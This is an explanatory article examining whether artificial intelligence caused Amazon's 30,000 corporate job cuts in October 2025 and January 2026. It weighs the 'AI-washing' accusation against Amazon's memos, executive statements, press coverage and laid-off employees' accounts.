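# Did AI drive Amazon's January 2026 layoffs? The "AI-washing" accusations and the evidence

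## What Amazon cut and what "AI-washing" means

Amazon eliminated about 30,000 office jobs in two rounds, the first in October 2025 and the second in January 2026. It was spending heavily on artificial intelligence at the time, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told staff in June 2025 that he expected AI to shrink the office workforce. Many people thought AI had caused the cuts. Others suspected "AI-washing", which here means blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. Amazon said that AI was not the reason for the vast majority of the January cuts, which counts against the accusation that it used AI as an excuse.

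### The two rounds

Beth Galetti, Amazon's senior vice president in charge of personnel, announced the first round of layoffs in a memo to staff on 28 October 2025. The company would cut about 14,000 corporate roles, a category that excludes warehouse and delivery workers. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Cut 14,000 Jobs as Jassy Looks to Ease Bureaucracy* (2025) reported cuts in logistics, payments, video games and cloud computing, among other units. The day before the memo, Reuters had reported, citing anonymous sources, that Amazon could cut as many as 30,000 corporate jobs. Amazon declined to comment when Retail Dive asked about that figure.

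On 28 January 2026, Galetti told staff that Amazon was cutting about 16,000 more roles. She said many teams had finished their reorganisation in October, while others "did not complete that work until now". The news was already out. *Amazon confirms 16,000 more corporate job cuts, bringing total to 30,000* (Soper and Bishop, 2026) describes a calendar invitation, apparently sent to some employees by mistake the day before, that mentioned "Project Dawn", an internal efficiency initiative.

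All this makes the January layoffs look like the second half of one plan. Nickelsburg (2026), in *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force*, described them as part two of a 30,000-person layoff. Reuters already had the full figure in October, so it is hard to explain the January layoffs by something new in the winter of 2025–26, such as a better AI model.

Amazon's two rounds of layoffs total 30,000 jobs. The company last gave a public figure for its corporate workforce in early 2023, when it was around 350,000. The January round is 4.6% of that number, and the two rounds together are 8.6%. These percentages are rough because the base is old, but subtracting all 27,000 positions that Amazon eliminated during 2023, and assuming no hiring since, would raise the combined share only to 9.3%. The cuts are about 2% of Amazon's 1.57 million employees, most of whom do not work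 in offices. Soper and Bishop noted that the total passed the 27,000 of 2023 and became the largest workforce reduction in the company's history.

The October and January figures count different things, so adding them together is imprecise. Galetti described the October figure as an "overall reduction", after allowing for hiring in other areas, whereas the January figure was the number of roles affected. Some people in those roles would also have found other jobs inside the company. The combined figure of 30,000 is therefore a poor measure of how much Amazon's office workforce shrank, though it is a fair measure of how many posts the company set out to remove.

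Amazon offered nearly identical terms in both rounds. Most employees (in January, most of those in the United States) had 90 days to look for another role at Amazon, with different timing in other countries. Those who found no role or chose not to look would get severance pay, health insurance benefits and help finding work elsewhere. Amazon put the severance cost of the October round at about $1.8 billion. The 90 days for the January round ended on 28 April 2026, when thousands of job losses took effect in Washington, California, New York and Maryland, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Thousands Across Multiple States as Fresh Stores Close* (2026).

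Galetti also wrote in January that a regular rhythm of broad reductions was "not our plan". In December 2026, Amazon cut fewer than 1,000 additional corporate jobs in its Kindle, books, Amazon Business and human resources units, according to Betz (2026), in *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*. These jobs are not part of the 30,000.

### The shops that closed the same week

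On 27 January, one day before the second round of layoffs, Amazon said it would close its Amazon Fresh supermarkets and checkout-free Amazon Go shops. The company said this was because it had not found "the right economic model needed for large-scale expansion". It planned to invest in grocery delivery and Whole Foods Market, the supermarket chain it bought in 2017.

Thousands of shop workers lost their jobs in these closures, and press reports sometimes combined them with the office layoffs. An Associated Press story in Carrier Management counted the two separately, giving 16,000 office jobs and about 5,000 retail workers named in notices that Amazon had sent to state agencies in California, Maryland and Washington. The true number of shop jobs was higher because Amazon had shops in other states too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found nearly 1,000 more in a Pennsylvania filing, and the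 Miami Herald reported another 691 in Northern Virginia, for roughly 6,700 shop jobs in the places reporters counted. The shop jobs are why some accounts give a total of 30,000 since October and others "well over 30,000".

However, Fortune (2026) reported on 29 January that some of the 16,000 corporate layoffs were related to the Go and Fresh closures. That makes sense, since a grocery chain also needs office staff. At least a few of the corporate cuts therefore have an obvious explanation that doesn't involve AI.

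### How "AI-washing" changed its meaning

The term "AI-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", the practice of exaggerating how environmentally friendly a product is. Gartner (2017), a research and advisory firm, used "AI washing" in July 2017 to criticize software vendors who labelled their products as AI too freely. In this older sense, a company falsely claims to use AI.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission gave that sense some legal weight in March 2024, when it announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI (SEC, 2024). Delphia had advertised that clients' data made its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed, but it had no such capability. The firms agreed to pay a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings, and the commission's chair, Gary Gensler, called their conduct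 "AI washing".

A company can also lie by understating its use of AI. *AI-washing* (2025), a study of how consumers judge companies' claims about AI, distinguishes "deceptive boasting", where a company overstates its use of AI, from "deceptive denial", where it hides or understates it. Consumers in the study minded denial more. In mid-2025, the suspicion about layoffs was also that companies were understating AI's role. OODA Loop's *In recent layoffs, AI's role may be bigger* noted that companies rarely linked job cuts to AI. It treated IBM, whose chief executive had said that chatbots replaced 200 human resources employees, as an outlier.

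On 19 October 2025, nine days before Amazon's first round of layoffs, Newsio (2025) reported the view of Fabian Stephany of the Oxford Internet Institute that companies were "scapegoating" AI for difficult decisions such as job cuts. In January 2026, the research firm Forrester called this practice "AI washing" in *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, an early use of the term for layoffs.

A New York Times article brought the term "AI-washing" into coverage of Amazon's layoffs around 1 February 2026, within days of the second round. The article, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Did AI take your job, or was your employer 'AI-Washing'?* (2026), says the term used to describe companies that falsely claimed to use AI, and now describes companies that stress AI when they explain layoffs, though "the picture may be more complex". Amazon is its first example, but it adds in brackets that Jassy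 had since walked back the link between AI and the layoffs.

Ha (2026), in *AI layoffs or 'AI-washing'?*, dropped that bracket when summarising the article for the technology site TechCrunch, and listed Amazon, with Pinterest, among companies "who blamed the technology for recent cuts". This is true of Pinterest but at best half true of Amazon. A day later, Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, more carefully reported the worry about AI-washing alongside Amazon's own explanation, which was bureaucracy.

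Later that month Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also used the term. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", while AI really was displacing other workers. Altman sells AI, so he is not a neutral judge of how many workers it displaces. But his wording suggests a useful test, which is whether the company would have cut the job anyway.

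### What could have caused a cut

The result of that test depends on the role AI might have played in the decision. The examples below are invented, and each concerns a single job.

**Direct replacement** means that an AI system already in use does the work. For example, an analyst who writes weekly sales summaries loses the job because a language model has been writing them since last summer. The work AI saves can also be spread across a team. If a coding tool saves each of five programmers a fifth of their week, it frees up one full-time job, and the programmer laid off may be someone who never used the tool. So AI may have replaced a job on the team even if an employee truthfully says that no AI was doing theirs.

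In an **anticipatory layoff**, a company cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work later. For example, a director might lay off a programmer because a coding tool is expected to take over the work next year. Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton School, thinks a great many "AI layoffs" are anticipatory. Three weeks before Amazon's January round, he told Fortune (2026) that headlines attribute layoffs to AI, while the companies actually say they expect AI to cover the work. The term also applies when a manager cuts a team first and then asks the remaining employees to fill the gap with AI tools.

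The charge of AI-washing is hard to prove for anticipatory layoffs, because outsiders cannot tell whether a director believed the forecast. A director who sincerely believed it and turned out to be wrong made a mistake but did not lie, whereas one who needed to save money and cited the forecast afterwards gave a false reason.

In **cuts to fund AI**, a company eliminates jobs to help pay for AI, whether or not AI can do the work. For example, it may lay off an events planner to spend the salary on a data centre. Such a company can truthfully say that it is not replacing people with AI. Data centres and chips count as capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counts announced layoffs, told Nickelsburg that such investments put "a lot of pressure" on technology companies to make cuts, but that it was much less clear whether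 AI was replacing jobs.

Then there are the **causes unrelated to AI**, and several have come up in connection with Amazon:

- Pandemic overhiring, or hiring in 2020 to 2022 beyond what later demand justified: a recruiter who joined in 2021 loses the job because the company now hires far fewer people.
- Surplus management layers: a manager whose only task is to supervise two other managers loses the job when those two start reporting one level higher.
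- Cheaper labour: an accountant in Seattle loses the job to someone who will do the same work for less pay.
- A closed business: a buyer who chose stock for the Fresh supermarkets loses the job because there are no shelves left to fill.

Cheaper labour is on the list partly because of N. Lee Plumb, a laid-off Amazon employee whose campaign for Congress opposed the technology industry's use of work visas.

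"Surplus layers" is the least clear-cut of these because it describes which jobs a company removed more than why it removed them. A layer may be surplus because the company grew too fast, or because AI tools now let one manager run a bigger team. Karan Girotra, a Cornell management professor, told the Associated Press that AI productivity could be leading companies to cut middle managers, though he thought the people making these decisions mostly need to cut costs.

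### Why "AI caused it" can be both true and false

A company can cut jobs for several reasons at once. Of the 16,000 jobs, some could have been cut because AI replaced the workers directly, some because of the grocery closures and a great many because of overhiring. A single job can also have several causes, because deciding how many people to cut is separate from deciding whom. For example, a finance department might set a savings target to help pay for data centres. A division head who then has to cut 50 posts might pick a team that grew too large in 2021 and that seems likely to need fewer people once everyone uses AI. Three of the causes above would have contributed to each of those 50 layoffs, and some of the jobs might still have been cut without one of them.

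The phrase "AI caused it" also has at least three readings. The narrow reading is that an AI system now does the work. The middle reading is that managers cut the job because of what AI can do or what they expected it to do. The broad reading is that the job would have survived without the AI boom. The table shows where each reading holds, assuming only one cause was at work.

| Cause of the cut | Narrow: AI does the work now | Middle: AI's present or expected abilities led to the cut | Broad: no AI boom, no cut |
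|---|---|---|---|
| Direct replacement | True | True | True |
| Anticipatory layoff | False | True | True |
| Cuts to fund AI | False | False | True |
| Causes unrelated to AI | False | False | False |

Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a layoff and still disagree about whether AI drove it. In much of the dispute over Amazon, one side denies that AI drove the layoffs in the narrow sense, while the other asserts that it did in the broad sense.

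AI-washing is a separate question, because the charge concerns what a company said as well as what it did. A company that overhired, cut jobs for that reason and admitted it is not AI-washing. If it cut jobs to pay for data centres but told investors that AI was now doing the work, its explanation was false, even though AI was the cause in the broad sense. If AI had replaced the workers and the company denied it, the denial would be deceptive, but that is close to the opposite of what Amazon's critics had in mind in February 2026.

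## What Amazon said about the cause, June 2025 to December 2026

### A forecast in June 2025

Jassy sent staff a memo about generative AI on 17 June 2025, and Amazon published it the same day. Most of it describes the company's AI products. Near the end, he wrote that as Amazon rolled out more AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf), it would need fewer people in some of today's jobs and more people in others. He said the net effect was hard to predict, but "in the next few years" he expected the corporate workforce to shrink "as we get efficiency gains from using AI extensively".

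This was a forecast, and Jassy announced no layoffs with it. He expected efficiency gains to come first and a smaller workforce to follow, which would be direct replacement. He also thought most of the change was still to come, since Amazon was "still at the relative beginning", many of the agents did not exist yet, and the 1,000 or so AI services it had built or started were a small fraction of what it would eventually build. This seems inconsistent with the idea that AI was already doing the work of 30,000 office staff that summer.

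Jassy also wrote in the June memo that he and his senior team would keep taking steps to make the company faster and give staff more "ownership", Amazon's word for responsibility over one's own work and decisions. He added that AI would be "a substantial catalyst here". This link between ownership and AI complicates Amazon's later explanation that its layoffs were about ownership and bureaucracy and mostly not about AI.

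### Three statements in three days

Early in her memo of 28 October, which Amazon also published, Galetti explained the 14,000 cuts as the continuation of a programme Jassy had announced the year before to remove layers of management and reduce bureaucracy. By her account, the programme was older than the June forecast.

She mentioned AI further down, when explaining why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. She wrote that the world was changing quickly and that AI, "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet", was letting companies innovate much faster than before. Amazon therefore needed fewer layers and more ownership, she wrote, so that it could move as fast as possible.

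In this argument, AI speeds up the whole market, and Amazon removes managers to keep pace. This differs from direct replacement, anticipatory layoffs and cuts to fund AI. It would make AI a cause only in the broad sense, and only if Amazon would have kept the extra layers of management had the market changed more slowly. That seems doubtful, because the programme began in 2024 and Galetti described it as already producing results.

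Galetti also wrote in the memo that Amazon was "shifting resources" towards its "biggest bets". Fortune (2025) pointed out in November that these bets include the tens of billions of dollars a year that Amazon spends on data centres and other infrastructure for AI. Galetti came no closer in either of her memos to acknowledging that Amazon was cutting jobs to fund AI. Fortune also thought it was probably an oversimplification to attribute the layoffs "entirely or even mostly" to AI replacing people.

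The second phrase is about 2026. Galetti wrote that Amazon expected, "as Andy talked about earlier this year", to hire in some areas while finding more places to remove layers and "realize efficiency gains". Halverson, in *Amazon to lay off 14,000 corporate employees*, took this as a reference to Jassy's comments on AI. That is probably right, because Jassy used the phrase "efficiency gains" in June. Galetti was therefore linking his forecast to cuts still to come, and the next big round was January's. This is the best evidence in Amazon's own words that AI had something to do with the 16,000 layoffs, but it is weak, since removing layers can also make a company more efficient.

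The press read the memo as blaming AI, and Amazon objected within hours. *Amazon is cutting 14,000 corporate jobs*, Hart's article for The Verge, ran under a line that described an executive as "blaming AI for the layoffs". After it appeared, Amazon spokesperson Kelly Nantel sent a statement that AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of reductions". Hart noted that she cited no specifics. The Daily Beast's *Amazon Axes Thousands of Jobs in AI Bloodbath* reported the same denial.

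Jassy gave his own account two days later, on the earnings call of 30 October (Amazon, 2025). Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, asked whether AI was making the company efficient enough to keep its headcount roughly flat. Jassy responded by discussing the layoffs. He said the announcement was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", and gave culture as the reason.

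Jassy explained that several years of fast growth had left Amazon with many more people and more layers. Extra layers, he said, weaken the ownership of the people who do the actual work, who should be making most of the easily reversed decisions themselves. His answer was about how the company was organised, but Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon's 14,000 layoffs weren't about cutting costs*, took "culture" to mean that the people laid off were a poor cultural fit.

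Jassy finished by saying that "the technology transformation happening right now" made it important to be lean, flat and fast, which was also Galetti's argument. Citing AI as a reason to hurry is consistent with his denial that AI drove the cuts if he meant only that AI was not doing the laid-off employees' work. He did not answer Mahaney's question about future headcount.

Gizmodo contrasted Jassy's denial with Galetti's memo, which had named AI. The contrast is fair, but Nantel had already played down the link on the day of the memo.

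Amazon's accounts suggest that the October cuts were not the ones Jassy had forecast. According to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*, Amazon charged severance for planned job cuts to its third quarter, which ended on 30 September. The company was therefore planning layoffs within about 15 weeks of Jassy's memo, which had forecast cuts over "the next few years". Either the gains from AI arrived far sooner than he expected, or these were different cuts. The second explanation is simpler and matches what he told investors.

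### January 2026

Galetti did not mention AI in her second memo, which Amazon published on 28 January, as CRN's *Amazon Layoffs* noted at the time. She repeated the October reasons (layers, ownership and bureaucracy). The only trace of the earlier argument is a remark near the end about "a world that's changing faster than ever". In October, a similar remark led straight into the passage on AI.

A few days later, Amazon told the Associated Press that AI was not the reason for the vast majority of the new cuts either (O'Brien, 2026, *Some companies tie AI to layoffs, but the reality is more complicated*). The emailed statement repeated Nantel's October denial almost word for word, along with most of the explanation that followed it. The repetition is natural if the January cuts completed October's plan, but it is poor evidence that anyone at Amazon had worked out how many of the 16,000 jobs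 had to do with AI.

| Date | Statement | Cuts it was about | What it said about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2025 | Jassy's memo | None yet | Expected to shrink the corporate workforce "in the next few years" |
| 28 October 2025 | Galetti's memo | October's 14,000 | Lets companies innovate faster, so Amazon needs fewer layers |
| 28 October 2025 | Nantel's statement to the press | October's 14,000 | Not the reason for "the vast majority" |
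| 30 October 2025 | Jassy on the earnings call | October's 14,000 | "Not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least" |
| 28 January 2026 | Galetti's memo | January's 16,000 | Nothing |
| Early February 2026 | Statement to the Associated Press | January's 16,000 | Not the reason for "the vast majority" |

Reporters often applied statements about one round of layoffs to another. O'Brien, in a story reprinted by Carrier Management (2026), wrote that many people assumed the January layoffs reflected Jassy's "push" to shrink the workforce through AI, then followed this with a quotation from June 2025, when it was a forecast. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) used the "culture" remark in its report on the January cuts. It dated the remark correctly but left out "not right now, at least", so it reads like a permanent denial. The Fox Business headline *Amazon to cut 16,000 roles as it looks to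 invest in AI* (2026) names AI as an aim, though Galetti had written only of investing in "strategic areas".

Nickelsburg reported that Amazon attributed the January cuts to causes other than AI, namely bureaucracy and overhiring during the pandemic. Neither of Galetti's memos mentions the pandemic or overhiring. The closest statement is Jassy's comment about several years of fast growth, but he was talking about the October cuts.

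### How much "vast majority" leaves open

Amazon has not said what share it meant by "the vast majority". If it meant 90%, AI could be the reason for 1,600 of the 16,000 January cuts, and if it meant 80%, for 3,200. The wording suggests that some people did lose their jobs because of AI, since Amazon could otherwise have said "none", but a careful press officer would avoid "none" anyway because a single counterexample would disprove it.

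The phrase "the reason" makes Amazon's statement more ambiguous than the missing percentage does. If AI was one of several causes of a job cut, Amazon could honestly count that job in the majority for which AI was not "the reason".

The spokesperson's denial might also not cover cuts made to fund AI, if the spokesperson meant only software doing people's work. Jassy addressed such cuts more directly when he said the layoffs were "not really financially driven," but he said this only about the October layoffs.

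So the denial is mostly evidence against the narrow claim that AI systems had taken over the work of most of the people who lost their jobs. It provides very little evidence about whether those jobs would have survived without the AI boom.

### Did Amazon AI-wash?

The AI-washing accusation does not fit the January layoffs, because Galetti did not mention AI and Amazon denied that AI was the reason for most of the cuts. Anyone who accuses Amazon of using AI as an excuse for the 16,000 job cuts has to rely on its statements about other matters.

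The October memo is less clear. Galetti asked why a successful company was cutting jobs, and AI was the only specific development she named in her answer, so a reader could reasonably conclude that AI was the reason. But she had already given a different reason at the top of the memo, and she never claimed that AI could do the work. Axios' *Amazon will cut 14,000 corporate roles, nods to AI-driven changes* (2025) noted that she brought up removing "layers" four times. She mentioned AI once. At most, she used AI to make an ordinary reorganisation sound more urgent, and Amazon that same day rejected the reading that AI was the reason for the cuts.

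Mahaney's question is good evidence against the charge. AI-washing is supposed to impress investors, and Ernie Tedeschi, a former White House economist, said in Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) that companies are under a lot of pressure to tell investors they are adopting AI. Mahaney, an analyst, gave Jassy an easy chance to tell them that AI would hold down the payroll, and Jassy declined, at least for the time being.

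Much of the link between AI and the layoffs came from the press. TechRepublic's *Amazon Cuts 14,000 Corporate Jobs, Citing AI as 'Most Transformative Technology'* (2025) reported that Amazon's payroll was shrinking and that AI played "a big role" in it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the October cuts "driven in part" by Amazon's adoption of AI, though it also cited overhiring and costs. Amazon's own statements gave reporters reason to make the connection. Jassy had predicted in June that AI would shrink the office workforce, and four months later Galetti announced office job cuts in a memo that praised AI and alluded to his prediction.

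### The opposite suspicion

Amazon may instead have played AI down. The June forecast was badly received, and Jassy soon softened his tone. In early July he still said that some roles would need fewer people (Fortune, 2025), but on the 31 July earnings call he promised that AI would make his colleagues' jobs more enjoyable (Lichtenberg, 2025). Nantel's denial in October followed hostile headlines. In January, after a single passage on AI had caused that trouble, Galetti did not mention it.

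Amazon also had a motive apart from its public image. Jassy had asked staff to experiment with AI and help build more of it, and people have less reason to do that if they think they will lose their jobs as a result.

This pattern fits a company that was hiding something, but it fits equally well a company that had been misunderstood in October and was more careful in January, because both would drop the sentence that caused the problem. Jassy's "not right now, at least" also looks wrong for a cover-up, because an executive trying to hide AI's role would not have volunteered that it might drive layoffs later.

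Jassy's next letter to shareholders is hard to reconcile with a general policy of playing AI down. In it, he said six engineers using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, did in 76 days what might have taken 40 people a year. If that is right, they used about a thirtieth of the labour. But this is one project, chosen by the head of the company that sells the tool, and the comparison relies on an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken. Jassy used the example to argue that AI makes it easier to rebuild a product from scratch. Still, if many teams at Amazon could do the same, his June forecast would look cautious.

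Amazon's shares rose more than 5% on 9 April 2026, the day the letter came out. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (2026) gave new figures on the cloud division's AI business as one possible reason. Amazon could evidently please investors by talking about AI without mentioning layoffs, so it had less need to present the layoffs as an AI success.

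### The smaller cuts of 2026

Amazon cut office jobs at least four more times in the second half of 2026. In July it eliminated an undisclosed number of jobs in the group that works on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could understand and learn as broadly as a person. Amazon attributed these cuts to a change of priorities among its AI projects. *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company was "sharpening our focus" on the projects that mattered most to customers.

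Amazon cut hundreds of jobs in its retail business in early October, including jobs in customer service, seller support and retail engineering, according to *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026). Jassy had said in his June 2025 memo that Amazon had rebuilt its customer service chatbot with generative AI, so customer service is a natural place to look for workers directly replaced by AI. However, this does not show that the chatbot led to the cuts.

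Later that month Amazon cut up to 250 jobs in its devices unit, mainly in software development. It said the cuts would improve efficiency and align teams with its product plans, according to Kanchwala, in *Amazon Lays Off About 250 Employees In Devices & Services Unit*, and Quasim (2026), in *Amazon cuts 250 jobs in devices unit*. Kanchwala put the earlier retail cuts at about 1,000. Software development is another field where AI tools are strong, so "efficiency" could refer to using them, but it could just as easily refer to cancelling a product.

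Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser explained the 1 December cuts to KIRO 7 by saying that the company had adjusted some teams because the new structure would "better enable us to deliver on our priorities" (*Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees*, 2026). EconoTimes noted that Amazon had not said AI directly caused the cuts (*Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent*, 2026).

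Excluding the July round, these reports cover at most about 2,250 jobs, compared with 30,000 in the two big rounds. The explanations for the July, devices unit and December cuts are vaguer than Galetti's claim that the company had too many layers. Almost any layoff could be described as a way to deliver on priorities, including one in which AI had taken over the work. More than a year after Jassy said "not right now", Amazon's stated reasons don't show whether that has changed.

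### How far to trust the speakers

Amazon had reason to exaggerate AI's role because investors might reward a company that could do more with fewer people. It also had reason to minimise that role because staff and the public might resent a company that replaced people with software. Weighing these incentives against each other can't establish how large AI's role was.

Jassy's denial is somewhat more credible than a statement emailed to a reporter after a bad headline, because he made it to investors. They were the people most likely to welcome the opposite answer, and US securities law forbids executives to mislead them on matters that affect an investment. But he hedged the denial so heavily, with two uses of "really" and one "at least", that it would be hard to prove false.

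Amazon's claim about management layers is easier to check than its claim about AI. If the company was mainly removing layers, managers should make up an unusually large share of the people it laid off. Early reports on the October layoffs differed. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the cuts mostly affected middle managers, whereas CRN's list of those laid off also included designers, applied scientists and software engineers.

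## What employees said about the cuts and Amazon's AI tools

Several people Amazon laid off, and some who kept their jobs, have talked to reporters or posted online. They know some things that Amazon's statements leave out, such as whether software had taken over any of their work before the layoffs. They disagree about why the cuts happened but agree more about the AI tools, which Amazon pushed hard and several of its programmers found unreliable.

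### N. Lee Plumb

O'Brien's Associated Press report on the January layoffs begins with N. Lee Plumb, who had just lost his job and was sure that failing to adopt AI wasn't the reason. According to the full text in Carrier Management, Plumb had worked at Amazon for eight years and was his team's head of "AI enablement", which presumably meant helping colleagues use AI tools. He had used the AI tool Kiro to "solve massive problems" in the company's compensation system. He said Amazon had flagged him as one of Kiro's top users, and that only five people in the company used it more "or had achieved more milestones".

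Plumb doubted that AI explained layoffs like his. He argued that AI has to produce a return on investment, and that cutting staff makes a company look efficient, attracts capital and raises its share price. So a company that was "bloated in the first place" could cut the surplus staff and credit AI, and "now you've got a value story".

Plumb was clearly describing AI-washing, but as something that "could potentially" happen, and he did not claim to know how Amazon had decided whom to cut. His argument also applies only to a company that attributes its cuts to AI, and Amazon had told O'Brien that AI was not the reason for most of these.

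Later versions of the story overstated Plumb's importance. IBTimes UK's *Employees Speak Out* called him Amazon's head of AI enablement and one of Kiro's top five users, and The American Bazaar also gave him the company-wide title. He held that title on one team, and he ranked sixth if five people used Kiro more than he did. The inflated title is the worse mistake because someone in charge of AI adoption across Amazon might have known whether the company planned to replace people with AI, while someone with that job on one team probably would not.

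IBTimes UK also said Plumb claimed that the laid-off employees' work had not disappeared and that fewer people now had to do it, but the Associated Press interview it quotes contains no such remark.

Plumb was also running for Congress as a Republican in Texas's 2nd district, near Houston. His Federal Election Commission form, *Statement of Candidacy* (2025), is dated 23 April 2025, nine months before the layoff. According to Branch Politics' *N. Lee Plumb*, he opposed new approvals in every employment-based visa category until the government had reviewed them all. He called his bid a "long shot". Steve Toth, a state representative, beat the incumbent, Dan Crenshaw, on 3 March 2026, as Ballotpedia's *Steve Toth (R) defeated incumbent Daniel Crenshaw (R)* reported. Plumb came last of the four candidates with 1,106 votes, or 1.7%.

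His campaign blamed job losses on foreign workers, which gave him a reason to play down AI's role. He had filed to run long before he lost his job, so his candidacy was not a reaction to the layoff. He said on a podcast that within five or six years his team at Amazon had gone from 95% American to having him as its only American. In May 2026, The American Bazaar reported, he posted Amazon's 30,000 job cuts beside the 33,181 positions the government had certified for it under the H-1B programme, which lets companies employ skilled foreign workers temporarily. Certification comes before a visa application and is not a hire, so the comparison does not show that foreign workers replaced the employees who were cut.

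### Does a heavy user's dismissal show that AI replaced nobody?

IBTimes UK drew the inference that made Plumb's story popular: "If AI were replacing workers, he should have been safe." This inference assumes that being good with AI protects a worker from being replaced by it.

Plumb's dismissal refutes only a strong form of the first assumption, that AI skill guarantees that a worker keeps their job. AI skill could still reduce the risk of being laid off quite a lot. Amazon cut about one in 22 of its office jobs in January. If it had chosen people at random, four or five of its hundred heaviest Kiro users would have lost their jobs. If heavy use halved a person's risk, about two still would have.

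The second assumption is wrong because companies cut roles and whole teams as well as individuals. When a director closes a team, even its best Kiro user leaves. Plumb's rank may also have counted against him. Branch Politics lists him as a former senior manager at Amazon, and Amazon said it was removing layers of management. The company's explanation fits his dismissal at least as well as his own does.

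A very productive user of an AI tool can make his own job unnecessary. Suppose six people maintain a pay system with a long list of faults, and one of them uses Kiro to fix in a month what would have taken the team most of a year. The team now needs only four people, and he may be one of the two laid off, especially if he is the most expensive. AI would then have caused the layoffs in the narrow sense, possibly including that of its heaviest user.

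There is no evidence that this happened to Plumb, and O'Brien does not report who or what took over his work. Such cases may be uncommon. Karan Girotra, the Cornell professor, told O'Brien that most of the gains from AI go to individual employees, who save time. He said a company has to reorganise its management before it can turn that saved time into a smaller workforce, and he wasn't convinced that Amazon had done so.

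### Other people who lost their jobs

A programme manager whom Amazon laid off in October told the Guardian that cheaper junior staff had taken over her work. That detail, which is missing from Plumb's story, points to cheaper labour as the reason. People were still doing the work, so AI had not simply replaced her, but it could still have played a part if the junior staff needed AI tools to do it. Hiring data would be needed to show whether Amazon moved towards junior staff in general, since this is only one person's experience.

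*AI Took My Job* (Kanchwala, 2026), by contrast, reported that Diana L., who had spent nearly 11 years at Amazon, claimed after the January round that AI had taken her job. India TV (2026) reported that she had spent years making her team's systems run more smoothly, then watched AI automate what she had built. It was the second time Amazon had laid her off.

Her account is the clearest claim of direct replacement among those published. She would have known whether software had automated her systems, so that part deserves some weight, but she would not necessarily have known whether that was why her job was cut. A manager who had to cut a fixed number of jobs might have chosen hers because the automation made it easy to do without. In that case, AI would have affected who was laid off but not how many people were. Another laid-off employee in Kanchwala's article blamed a high salary.

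Maria, a product manager who lost her job in January, described how small time savings could add up to a layoff. She was one of more than half a dozen current and former office staff interviewed for *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026), a Guardian article that identifies them only by first names or assumed names. If a team reports that it has automated two hours of someone's job, Maria said, "you need to convert that into savings on that job title". She called this the "unspoken math". By that reasoning, a company could cut one post in 20 after automating two hours of a 40-hour week. But the word "unspoken" suggests that Maria inferred this reasoning, and she did not describe a meeting in which anyone made the calculation.

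Dina, a software developer in New York, lost her job a few days after speaking to Bansal. She had joined Amazon two years earlier to write code, but by the end she mostly repaired code that AI had written. She said Kiro often produced faulty work, which she had to correct or undo completely before starting again. If her description is accurate, Amazon cut a job that its AI tools had made more necessary. That is evidence against direct replacement in her case, but not against an anticipatory layoff, since a manager might have believed that Kiro's code would soon need less repair.

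Most employees knew less about the cause of the layoffs and were largely guessing from public statements. A security engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, told a reporter that there had been clear signs of more cuts during the three months between the two rounds. The report, which ArcaMax carried, said January's layoffs had come with little transparency for the average worker.

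A former Amazon manager, whose comments appear in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, rejected both AI and overhiring, the two popular explanations for the layoffs. The manager, who had a degree in AI and had worked on it at Amazon, did not think the technology was accurate enough to replace 30,000 people, but admitted that the error rates might have improved since the manager left. The manager also doubted the overhiring explanation because the pandemic hires were three years in the past and Amazon had already laid those people off in 2022. But those layoffs may have reversed only part of the hiring, leaving Amazon still too big three years later.

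### The people who stayed

In July 2026, more than five months after the January cuts, *Amazon's 57,000 job cuts and the toll on those left* (Stanciuc, 2026) drew on CNBC reporting to describe rising workloads and a worse work-life balance among those who kept their jobs. The software had had some time to catch up by then, and if AI had taken over most of the work, the remaining staff should not have been much busier.

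Workloads could have grown because Amazon cut jobs to save money and left the work to the remaining employees, or because it cut jobs expecting AI to do work that it could not yet do. Heavier workloads fit badly with AI having directly replaced many workers, although the employees who complained may work on teams where AI helped least.

Some staff suspected that the cuts were paying for AI. More than 1,000 employees signed an open letter to Jassy in late November 2025, between the two rounds. According to Fortune (2025), they accused the company of forcing them to use AI while working to shrink the workforce in favour of AI investments. The signatories, who were anonymous, ranged from IT support technicians to Whole Foods cashiers. Few of them can have seen how Amazon set its budgets, so the letter is poor evidence of where the savings went, though it is good evidence of what these employees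 feared.

### How Amazon pushed its AI tools

Amazon launched Kiro, its AI coding tool, in July 2025. According to PPC Land, staff can describe what a program should do in everyday words, and Kiro helps with everything from planning to testing. Employees also used other AI tools, including an older coding chatbot, Amazon Q Developer.

Kiro is unlikely to have replaced the people cut in October. Amazon was already planning that round by the end of September, less than three months after Kiro launched. Even if staff had access to it before the launch, that is very little time for a new coding tool to take over the work of 14,000 people, many of whom didn't write code. If the January cuts were the second half of the same plan, Kiro is unlikely to have replaced those people either.

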